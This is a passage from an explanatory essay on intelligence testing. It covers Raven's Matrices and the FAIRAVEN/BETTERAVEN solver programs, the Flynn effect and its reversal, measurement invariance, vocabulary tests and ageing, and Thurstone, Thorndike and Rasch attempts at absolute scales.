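| Constant | A feature stays the same, but changes from one row to the next |
| Progression | A feature changes in steps, such as one, two and three black squares |
| Addition or subtraction | Two of the figures combine to make the third, or one is the difference between the others |
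| Three values | Each of three shapes or shadings appears once |
| Two values | A feature appears in two of the cells and is absent from the third |

Twelve students at Carnegie Mellon University thought aloud while solving 34 Raven's items, and a camera tracked where they looked. They all worked in much the same way, comparing neighbouring cells until they found one rule, then going back over the grid for the next. On items with two rules, they needed about ten seconds for each rule.

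The students got between 2 and 20 items wrong. Not counting constants, they failed 16 per cent of the time on items with one rule and 59 per cent on items with three or four. The number of rules alone accounted for 57 per cent of the variance in difficulty between items. In about half of the errors on items with several rules, the student never mentioned at least one of the features or rules, so these errors may have come from an incomplete analysis.

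Carpenter and colleagues wrote two programs to test this account. FAIRAVEN consisted of 121 if-then instructions. It compared the cells in a row, matched the pattern of similarities and differences to a rule, applied the rules to the bottom row and looked for the resulting figure among the options. It solved 23 of the 34 items, the same as the median student. It failed when several rules could apply, because it worked on them all at once and could not undo a wrong guess. It also could not handle the two-values rule, in which a figure has no counterpart in one of the cells.

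BETTERAVEN solved 32 items, about as many as the best student. It had the two-values rule and an extra component that took one rule at a time, recorded which goals it had reached, and went back when an attempt failed. Carpenter and colleagues then damaged this component so that holding too many rules pushed goals out of memory. A version that could hold five rules solved 4 fewer items than the intact program, and one that could hold three solved 11 fewer. The researchers concluded that people differ on the matrices mainly in how well they keep track of many goals at once and how well they form abstract rules.

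A second experiment supported the part about goals. Carpenter and colleagues taught 45 students a fixed strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where you move a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The students had to remember a growing list of intermediate steps, but they didn't have to discover anything. Their errors on the puzzle correlated at 0.77 with their errors on the matrices.

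There is some evidence against this account. If the matrices measured mainly the capacity to keep track of several rules at once, the harder items should depend on working memory much more than the easy ones. Unsworth and Engle (2005) describe earlier studies that suggest otherwise, in which differences in difficulty between items contributed little to the link with working memory. The programs also had an easier task than the students. People had written descriptions of the figures for them, and the programs recognised rules from a list instead of having to discover them.

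FAIRAVEN matched the median Carnegie Mellon student on a leading intelligence test, but it could only solve matrices. Like a pocket calculator, it had one ability without the others that go with it in people.

### Why the raw score gives only an order

The raw score on the Standard form is the number of correct answers out of 60. Like a count of the words someone knows, it measures ability only indirectly, and it is an ordinal measure of reasoning. Zero has no special meaning, since someone who guesses every answer gets eight or nine right on average. Each additional correct answer also doesn't represent an equal step in reasoning ability, because some items are much harder than others.

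Suppose Ann solves the 30 easiest items, Ben the 45 easiest and Cara the 54 easiest. The publisher then replaces ten of the items that Ben solved and Ann did not with ten that Cara can solve and Ben cannot. The scores become 30, 35 and 54. The order is the same and nobody's reasoning has changed, but Cara's lead over Ben has grown from 9 points to 19, while Ben's lead over Ann has shrunk from 15 to 5.

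According to Carpenter and colleagues, Raven ranked his item types by intuition and clinical experience, and the publishers of later editions selected and ordered items by how many people failed them.

Statistical models can improve on the raw count by accounting for each item's difficulty. The Rasch model, for example, places people and items on the same scale, so that the gap between a person and an item gives the chance of a correct answer. Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*, note that answers to Raven's Matrices fit this model fairly well, at least compared with other tests not designed to fit it.

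*Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test* (Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson, 2024) examines the answers of 113,671 Norwegian adolescents who took a similar test for the armed forces. A single dimension fitted the answers well, but precision was generally poor in the upper part of the scale because the test had too few hard items. The results therefore give little information about how far the best reasoners were ahead of the merely good ones. That part of the human range matters most for claims about minds beyond it.

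### Whether the matrices are a pure measure of g

Some evidence supports the idea that the matrices measure g almost purely. Psychologists can map tests so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce one such map, based on data from 241 high school students, with Raven's near the centre. Complex reasoning tests lie close together in the middle whatever their content, while simple tests lie near the edge in separate clusters for words, numbers and shapes.

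A test can be central among intelligence tests without being a pure measure of general intelligence (g). Gignac's *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence* (2015) sets out three conditions for a pure measure: the matrices would need a remarkably high correlation with g, they would have to share nothing with a narrower group of tests beyond what g explains, and almost nothing in their scores could be specific to the matrices.

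Data from the previous section count against all these claims. Johnson and colleagues' first study included Raven's among its 42 tests, but Raven's was not one of the four with the highest loadings on g. Its loading was therefore no higher than 0.81, so g accounted for at most about two thirds of the variance in its scores.

Tests of this kind also share something narrower than g. The Dutch seamen in Johnson's study took several test batteries, and the general factor from the battery of abstract-figure tasks agreed least with those from the other batteries. If reasoning with abstract figures were simply g, that battery should have given the best estimate of the general factor.

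Scores on the matrices also depend on skill specific to the test. BETTERAVEN used the two-values rule in nine of the eleven hardest items, and Carpenter and colleagues found that some students knew this rule and others did not. They also cite a study of 425 Navy recruits in which low scorers' results on the matrices at first correlated at only 0.08 with a broad battery of aptitude tests. Training that discouraged shortcuts, such as ruling out answers without analysing the grid, raised this correlation to 0.43. The training made no difference for high scorers. So a low score on the matrices may reflect a poor approach to the puzzles more than a low level of g.

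The matrices' relation to g also varies between populations. *Raven's test performance of sub-Saharan Africans*, a systematic review, found that the matrices were relatively weak indicators of general intelligence in African samples, although they were about as reliable as in Western samples and predicted outcomes about as well. A test can therefore be reliable and predict outcomes in two populations without measuring the same mixture of abilities in both.

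### Cattell's hope and the rise in scores

Raymond Cattell, who drew the distinction between fluid and crystallized ability, published his Culture Fair Intelligence Test in 1949. He regarded fluid ability as largely biological. If a test contained no words and no school knowledge, he reasoned, it should measure fluid ability without favouring anyone's upbringing. (His test used a standard deviation of 24 points instead of 15, so a Cattell IQ of 148 is the same rank as a 130 on most other tests.)

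A test without words still depends on some things that people learn. Fox and Mitchum give the example of an item with a wide triangle, a narrow one and one with a fold in it. Anyone who has been to school sees three triangles, but the figures are physically different, and someone who has not learned that category might not group them.

The strongest evidence against culture-fairness is that scores rose quickly over the twentieth century. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports average gains per decade of three points for full IQ, three to four for fluid ability and two for crystallized ability. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*,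 give total gains from 1909 to 2013 of about 30 points for full IQ, 35 for fluid ability and 25 for crystallized ability. According to Fox and Mitchum, scores rose most on Raven's Matrices.

Cattell's reasoning predicts the opposite. Culture changed a great deal in those years, so scores should have changed most on tests of acquired knowledge and stayed about the same on wordless puzzles.

Genetic change is a poor explanation for such a fast rise. Fox and Mitchum cite a study of 69,000 pairs of Norwegian brothers in which scores also rose within families. Better nutrition probably helped, but food supplements have small effects on scores, and the gains do not match improvements in diet by region or period. Flynn thought scores rose because modern life trains people to look for abstract relations, which they rarely needed to do a century ago.

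Schooling is one likely source of the habit. Brouwers, Van de Vijver and Van Hemert (2009), in *Variation in Raven's Progressive Matrices scores across time and place*, combined 798 samples totalling 244,316 people in 45 countries, from studies published between 1944 and 2003. Scores were related to how far education had spread in a country, how much schooling the people in a sample had, and the year of publication, each independently of the other two. Scores rose over time in both rich and poor countries, though the rise seemed smaller in rich ones.

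These are correlations, and countries with more schooling are also richer and healthier, so Brouwers and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of schooling. Carpenter and colleagues cite more direct evidence that teaching can matter. In one experiment, sixth-graders learned a general strategy for solving matrices, much like the one the two programs use, and their scores improved.

### Where scores have stopped rising

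The rise has slowed or reversed in several countries. The review *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that scores in Denmark rose from the 1950s to the 1980s and declined from the early 2000s. In Finland, scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then fell. In Norway, arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to drop sharply in the mid-1990s.

Researchers disagree about why scores have fallen. The Finnish researchers suggested that people with lower scores were having more children. But Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, report that both the rise and the fall appear when they compare Norwegian brothers with the same parents. A change in which families have more children cannot produce a decline between brothers. Other researchers point to calculators and to vocabulary tests full of dated words. *To g or Not to g?*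 notes that some doubt there is a general reversal and suspect problems of method.

Scores on figure puzzles have also fallen. Oberleiter and colleagues compared three representative samples of German 15-year-olds, 19,474 in all, who were asked to work out the next two figures in a series. Between 2012 and 2022, performance fell by the equivalent of about five IQ points per decade, with most of the decline before 2018.

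### Measurement invariance

Comparing generations requires measurement invariance, just as comparing countries does. Stated exactly, people with the same underlying ability must have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Two groups that are equally good at finding and keeping track of rules could still score differently on a test of 60 matrices, 20 of which need the two-values rule. If the first group has seen puzzles of this kind before, its members might solve 70 per cent of all the items, or 42. The second group might also solve 70 per cent of the 40 ordinary items, or 28. But if none of its members realises that an absent figure can be part of a pattern, they would guess among eight options on the other 20 and get 2.5 right on average, for an average score of 30.5. The gap of 11.5 points would come entirely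 from one unfamiliar idea, and a single hint might close most of it.

Within each group, the scores would still rank people sensibly, so good evidence that a test works among people of one background does not settle whether it can compare them with people of another. The same applies to national averages on Raven's. Brouwers and colleagues' findings on education and the findings on African samples both suggest that the scores reflect different things in different places.

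Fox and Mitchum looked for a failure of this kind between generations. They compared the share of people who solved each item of the Advanced form in two groups of young adults, 2,256 born around 1940 and 1,611 born around 1990. The groups solved about the same share of items on average, 60 and 63 per cent, but they did well on different items.

The later generation had its advantage on items where a solver must treat figures that look quite different, and sit in different places, as playing the same part, such as seeing that two crosses in one row and two circles in the next are both "a pair". After allowing for the number of rules, the correlation between this feature of an item and the gain on it was 0.60. The number of rules had almost no relation to the gain (−0.10), although it strongly predicted difficulty within each generation. So the ability to handle many rules at once, which separated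 good students from average ones in Carpenter and colleagues' experiments, does not seem to explain the difference between the generations.

The comparison was not ideal, because the earlier group consisted of British air force recruits, applicants for telephone engineering and trainee teachers, most of them men, while the later group consisted of students from four countries, most of them women. In a second study, Fox and Mitchum compared two groups with average ages of 73 and 19. At the same raw score, the older people had worked out more rules than the younger ones, so the raw score did not mean the same thing in the two groups. Age could have played a part, since matrix scores decline in later life. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (Fox and Mitchum, 2014) therefore used data that separate generation from age, and again reported violations of invariance, this time on tests of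 letter and word series.

The Norwegian armed forces have used the same test of figure matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning since 1954. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, attribute the later decline in scores mainly to the word and number tests, and find that it reflects those specific abilities rather than the general factor. They also dispute that changes in the general factor drove the earlier rise.

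The German decline passed the statistical checks for invariance, which makes a real loss of skill at figure puzzles more credible. But these checks can only detect changes in how hard the items are relative to one another. Anything that made all the items harder by the same amount would look like a loss of ability. The German students took the test on paper in 2012 and on computers in 2018 and 2022, and most of the drop came between 2012 and 2018.

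### What a gain of 35 points means

The rise in fluid scores is evidence that IQ points are not amounts of intelligence. By the standards of 2013, the average person of 1909 would have a fluid IQ of about 65, lower than 99 per cent of people in 2013. Nearly two thirds of the population of 1909 would score below 70, a traditional cut-off for intellectual disability. People who score that low today often have serious difficulty at school and in everyday life, but nothing suggests that most adults in 1909 had such difficulty.

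People probably did get better at finding abstract relations between unfamiliar figures, and this may well help them in science or programming. But the score gains were uneven across abilities, and even across the items of a single test, so they are a poor measure of how much intelligence as a whole has changed.

Among people who grew up at the same time with similar schooling, a difference in matrix scores is still informative because it tends to come with differences on many other mental tests. A difference of the same size between generations, or between countries with very different schools, need not come with the same differences on other tests. Average height also rose during the twentieth century, but a centimetre is the same length whether we are comparing generations or brothers.

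## Vocabulary tests and how abilities change with age

A vocabulary test is among the best single measures of general ability, though one might expect it to measure schooling. It tests only what people have learned, which Raven tried to leave out of his Matrices test. Someone who has never seen the word "taciturn" can't work out its meaning by studying the word.

Feingold (1982), in *The Validity of the Information and Vocabulary Subtests of the WAIS*, uses figures from the 1955 manual of Wechsler's test for adults. Vocabulary and general knowledge scores each correlated with full IQ in the mid 0.80s. The correlation between Wechsler's whole test and the Stanford-Binet was no higher.

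This figure is inflated because vocabulary is one of the eleven subtests in the full IQ, so it is partly being correlated with itself. For the fifth edition of the children's test, the *Technical and Interpretive Manual Supplement* (Wechsler, 2014) reports correlations with and without this overlap. Removing it lowers the correlation from 0.78 to 0.68 at age 10. From ages 8 to 11, the corrected correlation stays between 0.65 and 0.68, and none of the other six subtests in that test's full IQ has a higher one. At ages 6 and 7, it is only 0.56 and 0.51, and several other subtests have higher correlations.

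The pattern is similar in adults. Canivez and Watkins (2010), in *Investigation of the Factor Structure of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale*, analysed the scores of 2,200 people aged 16 to 90 on ten subtests. Vocabulary had the second-highest loading on the general factor, at 0.70, compared with 0.74 for arithmetic and 0.66 for a test of matrix puzzles. But vocabulary is no purer a measure of g than Raven's. The general factor accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in vocabulary scores, and a narrower verbal ability for another 31 per cent.

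Vocabulary tests have an advantage partly because their scores are consistent. In the 1955 test, scores on two halves of the vocabulary test correlated at more than 0.9. By Spearman's formula for errors of measurement, a test with a consistency of 0.94 shows about 97 per cent of its true correlation with something else, compared with 84 per cent for a test with a consistency of 0.70.

Feingold also looked at outcomes outside the test, such as college grades, years of education and job performance. Vocabulary alone had a median correlation of 0.38 with these, the same as the full IQ score. He concluded that the other ten subtests did not improve prediction. That conclusion is probably too strong, since most of the studies had fewer than 100 people and most of the outcomes were grades or years of schooling.

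### Learning words from context

The usual explanation is that people learn few of their words from lessons or dictionaries. They come across a word, partly guess its meaning, and improve the guess the next time they see it. Someone who reads about a taciturn uncle who sat silently through dinner, and later about a taciturn witness who annoyed a lawyer, can infer that taciturn people say little. This takes some of the same reasoning as a matrix puzzle, because the reader has to find what several cases have in common. A person who infers slightly more from each encounter will know many more words after twenty years.

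Jensen (2001) makes a related argument in *Vocabulary and general intelligence*. He holds that vocabulary reflects g more than most tests do because understanding a word requires a grasp of concepts and of what other people have in mind. The low correlations at ages six and seven fit the idea that vocabulary takes years to become a good record of how well someone learns.

Evidence also suggests that context contains enough information for this kind of learning. *A Solution to Plato's Problem* describes a statistical program that used a large body of text to learn a good deal about which words have similar meanings. It started with a general method of learning and no knowledge of language. But it could not have solved a matrix puzzle. If such a simple method can learn meanings from enough text, a large vocabulary might reflect how much a person has read more than how well they reason.

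The main objection to vocabulary as a measure of intelligence is that people differ greatly in how much language they encounter. These differences begin early. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Word Learning* explains that children often learn their first words when they and a caregiver are paying attention to the same thing, which gives an advantage to children whose parents have time to talk to them.

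Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Words Do We Know?*, estimate how far exposure could differ. A person who got all his language from conversation would speak or hear about 11.7 million words a year. A person who read for 16 hours a day at 300 words a minute would see 105 million. The number of different words grows more slowly than the total, because common words keep coming back. In the formula that Brysbaert and colleagues use,

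different words ∝ (total words)^0.56

so nine times as much language contains about 3.5 times as many different words. By the age of 20, the talker would have met 84,000 different words and the reader 292,000, counting names and inflected forms. Nobody lives quite like either of them, but exposure alone could clearly produce large differences between people who learn equally well.

Ability and exposure are hard to separate, because people who find reading easy tend to read more. Brysbaert and colleagues found a large vocabulary gap between people with more and less education, and most of it seemed to open during the years of study. This may be because university teaches people words, or because those who learn words easily are more likely to go.

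As with the matrices, comparisons work best among people with similar upbringings. A girl who speaks Spanish at home may know as many words as her classmates but fewer of them in English. The U.S. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Subtest Estimates of the WISC Full Scale IQ's for Children* used vocabulary and a block puzzle to predict the full IQs of 1,310 children. It gives separate equations for white, Black and Mexican-American children, as well as one for the whole sample.

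### How many words people know

Unlike most mental measures, a count of the words a person knows has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one person's vocabulary is twice as large as another's. The ratio depends on what counts as a word and what counts as knowing it.

Brysbaert and colleagues made a list of 61,800 English lemmas. A lemma is the basic form of a word, so "display", "displays" and "displayed" count as one. In their online test, 221,268 people each saw 67 random words from the list and 33 invented ones, and marked the words they knew. To correct for guessing, the researchers subtracted the percentage of invented words each person marked from the percentage of real words. For example, someone who marked 50 of the 67 real words and one of the 33 invented ones would score 74.6 − 3.0 = 71.6 per cent, or about 44,200 lemmas.

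The researchers also grouped the lemmas into about 18,300 word families, so "help", "helpless" and "helplessly" count as one family. The results below are for native speakers of American English. The low and high columns give the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| What is counted | Age | Low | Median | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemmas | 20 | 27,100 | 42,000 | 51,700 | 1.9 |
| Lemmas | 60 | 35,100 | 48,200 | 56,400 | 1.6 |
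| Word families | 20 | 6,100 | 11,100 | 14,900 | 2.4 |
| Word families | 60 | 9,000 | 13,400 | 16,700 | 1.9 |

At age 20, a person with a large vocabulary knows 1.9 times as many lemmas as a person with a small one, but 2.4 times as many word families. The ratios differ because people with small vocabularies know mainly the big families, so their count shrinks more when each family, rather than each lemma, is counted once. The family of "man" has 325 lemmas, including "repairman" and "congressman", while the family of "foramen", an opening in a bone, has four.

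Estimates of vocabulary size also depend on how well someone must know a word for it to count. Participants only had to recognise a word, and some may have known little more than that it exists. Brysbaert and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used the same set of dictionary words. University graduates who marked the words they knew had an average vocabulary of 17,200 words. Students who had to give a synonym or an explanation averaged only 9,800, though most of them were younger and in their first year.

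A stricter test could raise or lower the ratio. If the person with 27,100 lemmas can explain 40 per cent of them and the person with 51,700 can explain 60 per cent, the ratio rises from 1.9 to 2.9. But the extra words that only the second person recognises are mostly rare, and people are worse at using rare words. If both people can use 60 per cent of the 27,100 more common lemmas, and the second can use 30 per cent of the other 24,600, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

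Even for simple recognition, 1.9 is probably too low for the population as a whole. Many of the people who know the fewest words are unlikely to choose to take a vocabulary test online. The high scorers already knew 84 per cent of the list, which left out many specialist terms. Brysbaert and colleagues doubt that a longer list would add much, but they cite a German study in which adults knew 73,000 of 117,000 lemmas.

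None of these figures is a ratio of intelligence, since a person who knows no English words can still have verbal ability. Testing each person in their own language would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how vocabulary grows with ability. Knowing 1.9 times as many words would mean having 3.6 times the ability if vocabulary grew in proportion to the square root of ability, but only 1.4 times if it grew in proportion to the square. The two people would rank in the same order either way.

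Exposure has a similar problem, though it at least has its own unit. By the formula above, someone would have to read about 3.1 times as much text to meet 1.9 times as many different words. On a deviation IQ scale for vocabulary, the same two people would score about 75 and 125. All three comparisons describe the same gap, but only the figure of 1.9 is a ratio of vocabulary.

### How abilities change with age

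In the vocabulary data, the average 60-year-old knows about 6,200 more lemmas than the average 20-year-old, or one more for every two or three days of age difference. The median number of lemmas known keeps rising until about age 70.

Age affects reasoning and memory scores differently from vocabulary scores, and psychologists saw this almost as soon as they began to test adults. *Cognition in Healthy Aging* describes an early study by Jones and Conrad, who gave the US Army's tests from the First World War to 1,191 people aged 10 to 60. Age made only a small difference to scores on general information and on a test of synonyms and antonyms, but a larger difference to scores on number series and verbal analogies. Analogy tests use words too, so the effect of age seems to depend on whether a test requires remembering what one has learned or working out something new.

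Later researchers have tried to find the age at which each ability peaks. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* estimates that executive function, which includes controlling one's attention, peaks at 22, memory for events and lists at 28, and working memory at 34. All three fall steeply after about 75. The estimate for memory is less certain because many people got nearly everything right on some of the memory trials, so those trials could not detect further improvement.

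Other studies give different ages. In *Cognitive performance from childhood to old age and intergenerational correlations*, which covers several generations of Finns aged 7 to 92, learning and memory peaked before 20, while working memory stayed level or improved during adulthood. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* pools three studies that followed 14,389 adults. Attention, language and executive function began to fall in the early 30s, but memory showed no clear decline until after 50. Language tests often measure how quickly someone can produce words, which can slow down while their vocabulary keeps growing. Individuals also varied widely around the average.

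Fluid ability does not peak at a single age, and education may shift the peak. *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* reports that test performance peaked at 17 among people who had finished only high school and at 22 among those with a bachelor's degree. Each group left education at roughly the age its performance peaked, so some of the early decline may come from losing practice at the kind of thinking that tests require.

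### Ageing and generational change

The vocabulary data come from people of different ages tested at one time, so they mix ageing with generational change. The 60-year-olds grew up forty years before the 20-year-olds, with different schools and reading material. Generational change matters a lot for fluid tests. At the twentieth-century rate of three to four IQ points per decade, people born forty years apart would differ by 12 to 16 points at the same age. A psychologist who tested both generations on the same day could mistake this difference for a decline with age, even if nobody had got worse.

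The same effect would work in the opposite direction for vocabulary. Scores on tests of acquired knowledge rose by about two points per decade, so if later generations knew more words at each age, the comparison would understate how much people learn with age. On the other hand, Brysbaert and colleagues think their list is most likely to lack regional and recently introduced words, and omitting new words would disadvantage young people. The older volunteers may also have been unusually keen readers.

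Following the same people over time removes the differences between generations, but two other effects can hide a decline. People get better at tests they have taken before, and those whose health is failing tend to drop out. The declines in the pooled study of 14,389 adults are more convincing because they appeared in all three groups despite these effects.

Researchers rely on the stability of word knowledge to estimate a person's past ability. *Cognitive Change Before Old Age (11 to 70) Predicts Cognitive Change* follows people who took an intelligence test at 11 and further tests from 70 to 82. The researchers had no scores from between 11 and 70, so they used a word-reading test at 70 to estimate each person's peak adult ability. This method would make little sense if word knowledge fell as quickly as reasoning. But it does not prove that vocabulary keeps growing, and a person may still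 recognise a word after forgetting exactly what it means.

### Whether a 60-year-old is more intelligent than a 20-year-old

An ordinary IQ ranks people only within their own age group, so answering this question requires a common standard for both. The median 60-year-old's vocabulary is about 0.8 standard deviations above the average for 20-year-olds. Suppose that her score on new reasoning problems is 1.2 standard deviations below their average (an invented figure). If vocabulary has a weight of w and reasoning has the rest, her overall score is

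0.8w − 1.2(1 − w)

With equal weights, she scores 0.2 standard deviations below the average 20-year-old. If vocabulary counts for three quarters of the total, she scores 0.3 above. Their scores are equal when vocabulary counts for 60 per cent.

The loadings on g don't determine how to weigh a gain in vocabulary against a loss of reasoning. In Canivez and Watkins's analysis, vocabulary and matrix puzzles had almost the same loading, but the loadings came from correlations averaged over separate age groups. Among people of the same age, those who know more words tend to be better at the puzzles. Between the ages of 20 and 60, however, word knowledge goes up while reasoning tends to go down.

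A 60-year-old who knows more words and solves more puzzles than a particular 20-year-old scores higher overall, however the two abilities are weighted. Whether the average 60-year-old scores higher than the average 20-year-old depends on the weights, which depend on what the abilities are for. An editor of historical documents might reasonably give most of the weight to vocabulary, while someone choosing people to learn an unfamiliar computer system might give most of it to reasoning.

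## Attempts to measure intelligence on an absolute scale

Since the 1920s, psychologists have tried to build scales whose unit stays the same size at every age and level of ability. If they have succeeded, the second of the four claims, that intelligence has a unit, is right.

### Thurstone's scale for schoolchildren

Louis Thurstone worked on this problem before he turned to primary abilities. He was dissatisfied with mental age because it has two possible meanings, which he explained in *The Mental Age Concept*. A mental age of eight can mean the average score of eight-year-olds or the score at which test-takers are eight years old on average. These two scores usually differ because age and test performance do not correlate perfectly.

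Thurstone published his own method in 1925 in *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests*, using 3,000 London schoolchildren's answers to Binet's questions. He assumed that intelligence follows a normal curve among children of the same age, so the share who pass a question determines its distance from the average for that age, in standard deviations. Question 40 was passed by 39.1 per cent of seven-year-olds, which puts it 0.28 standard deviations above their average. Among eight-year-olds, 68.2 per cent passed, which puts it 0.47 standard deviations below their average.

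The question itself is equally hard whoever answers it, so both measurements should lead to the same point on the scale:

M₇ + x₇σ₇ = M₈ + x₈σ₈

Here M is the average for an age group, σ is its standard deviation, and x is the distance of the question from the average. Because both age groups answered dozens of the same questions, Thurstone could calculate one group's average and standard deviation from the other's, then repeat this for each older group. He set the zero at the average for three-year-olds and used their standard deviation as the unit. On this scale, seven-year-olds had an average of 4.06 and eight-year-olds 4.88. Question 40 was at 4.43 based on the younger group's answers and 4.17 based on the older group's, and Thurstone used the midpoint, 4.3.

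On this scale, intelligence grew nearly as fast at age 14 as at age 9, and the spread among 14-year-olds was nearly twice that among three-year-olds. Thurstone thought that tests had too few hard questions, which led some people to believe mistakenly that growth stopped in the mid-teens.

Thurstone's method assumes that ability is normally distributed within each age group. He checked this by plotting the x values of one age group against those of the next. The points lay close to a straight line, with correlations above 0.97 for every pair of neighbouring ages. But this shows only that some scale exists on which both groups have normal distributions, not that ability itself is normally distributed.

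Incomes illustrate the problem. Suppose a researcher knew only what share of each age group earned more than certain amounts, and assumed that incomes follow a normal curve. Incomes are in fact bunched at the low end with a long tail of high earners, and their logarithms are much closer to normal. Thurstone's method would therefore produce a scale of logarithms, on which the step from $20,000 to $40,000 is as large as the step from $40,000 to $80,000. The researcher's plots would still be straight, so the researcher could not tell from them that the scale's unit was not a dollar.

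In *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement* (1928), Thurstone went further and claimed to have located the zero point of intelligence from its variability. The spread of scores shrinks towards younger ages, and he took zero to be the point where, if the trend continued, there would be no spread.

The estimated zero point of intelligence depends heavily on the data used. On the 1925 scale, a line through the figures for three- and seven-year-olds reaches zero spread 12.2 units below the three-year-olds' average, while a line through the figures for seven- and eight-year-olds reaches it only 2.6 units below that average. The first line would make the average eight-year-old 1.4 times as intelligent as the average three-year-old, and the second would make them 2.9 times as intelligent. In 1928 Thurstone used results from several tests, which should give a steadier line. Even so, zero spread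 does not imply zero ability, since people could all have the same ability without having none.

### Thorndike's ladder of tasks

Edward Thorndike, a psychologist at Columbia University, built a scale that ran from severely disabled adults to the most able college graduates. *The Measurement of Intelligence* (Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues, 1927) describes the scale, called CAVD after its four kinds of task: completing sentences, arithmetic, vocabulary, and following directions or understanding a passage. It had 17 sets of 40 tasks, ten of each kind, labelled A to Q in order of difficulty. A person passed a set by getting at least 20 of the 40 tasks right.

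No single group could be measured with all 17 sets, because a set that challenges a graduate can't measure an adult with a mental age of three. Thorndike and his colleagues therefore linked the sets through a chain of overlapping groups, including residents of institutions, pupils in special classes, ordinary schoolchildren, army recruits and students. The unit was the standard deviation of ninth-grade pupils, and sets A and Q were 20 units apart.

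Some steps in the method were weak. Three estimates of the spread among adults with a mental age of six were 1.09, 1.22 and 0.17 units, and the researchers used the average. For the special classes, they made what they admitted was an arbitrary allowance for reading the tasks aloud.

The zero point was even less certain. Thorndike and colleagues asked experts to rate very easy tasks and concluded that set A lay 23 units above zero difficulty, which put set Q at 43. This implied that the top one per cent of people were less than twice as high on the scale as the residents of an asylum, and that a child of three had already reached two thirds of their final level. They expected many critics to find such figures preposterous, and conceded that the 23 might be 13, 10 or lower. If it were 10, set Q would be at 30, and the ratio between the two sets would rise from 1.9 to 3.

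Their main defence was that people confuse the height of an intellect with its "area", meaning all the tasks it can do. There are many more hard tasks than easy ones, so an intellect at height 40 might have twenty, two hundred or even two thousand times the area of one at height 20. This is a reasonable point, but it weakens the claim that intelligence has a unit, because the same two people could differ by a factor of two or of two thousand depending on whether one measures height or area.

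### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a different approach in 1960. He did not need to assume that ability follows a normal curve, because his model describes what happens when one person meets one question. If b is the person's ability and d is the question's difficulty, then

chance of a correct answer = e^(b − d) ÷ (1 + e^(b − d))

where e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, b − d is zero, e⁰ is 1, and the chance is 1 ÷ 2, or 50 per cent.

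The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds of a correct answer are e^(b − d). If Ann and Ben try the same question, her odds divided by his are

e^(b_Ann − d) ÷ e^(b_Ben − d) = e^(b_Ann − b_Ben)

In Rasch's model, the ratio of two people's odds of answering a question correctly does not depend on how difficult the question is. If Ann has three times Ben's odds on an easy question, she should have three times his odds on a hard one too. Engelhard explains in *Thorndike, Thurstone, and Rasch* that Rasch wanted comparisons between people not to depend on which questions they answered, and comparisons between questions not to depend on who answered them.

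The Woodcock-Johnson, another major intelligence test, reports Rasch scores in units called W. The publisher chose the unit so that each 10-point increase triples the odds of answering a given item correctly.

| Person's score minus question's difficulty | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| −10 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 20 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
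| 30 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

An increase of ten points always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, but it raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points in the middle of the table and only 6 at the bottom.

Engelhard applied Thurstone's method and the newer Rasch model to the same data, answers that pupils in grades seven and eight gave to language questions in the 1910s. The question difficulties from the two methods correlated at 0.999. This is reassuring about the arithmetic but is weak evidence that the units are real. Both methods convert percentages into distances by nearly the same curve, so they would agree even if that curve were wrong. Two neighbouring grades also cover only a small range of ability, over which almost any two reasonable scales are close to proportional.

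### Growth and spread in change-sensitive scores

The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet has a Rasch-based score for people of all ages, called the change-sensitive score (CSS). *Stanford-Binet Intelligence Scales*, the product page from the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, describes the CSS as a conversion of raw totals. This works because, under the Rasch model, everyone who gets the same number right on the same set of questions has the same estimated ability, whichever questions those were.

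The CSS probably uses the same unit as the W scale. The tests that use them came from the same publisher, and both scales give the average ten-year-old a score of 500. *Converting IQ at a Given Age to an Absoloute (Rasch) Measure* (2016), a post on the blog Mind's Basis, states that the scales are the same. The shared score of 500 does not prove this, because two scales can agree at one point and still have units of different sizes. The odds below assume that the unit is the same.

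Ruf reprints a table of the average score at each age, which shows how quickly growth slows down.

| Age | Average CSS | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years 3 months | 435 | |
| 5 years | 470 | 12.7 |
| 10 years | 500 | 6.0 |
| 16 years 2 months | 510 | 1.6 |

Children gain 65 points between the ages of two and ten and only 10 between ten and sixteen. If the average ten-year-old has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, the average sixteen-year-old has a 75 per cent chance, and the average five-year-old, who is 30 points below the ten-year-old, has a less than 4 per cent chance.

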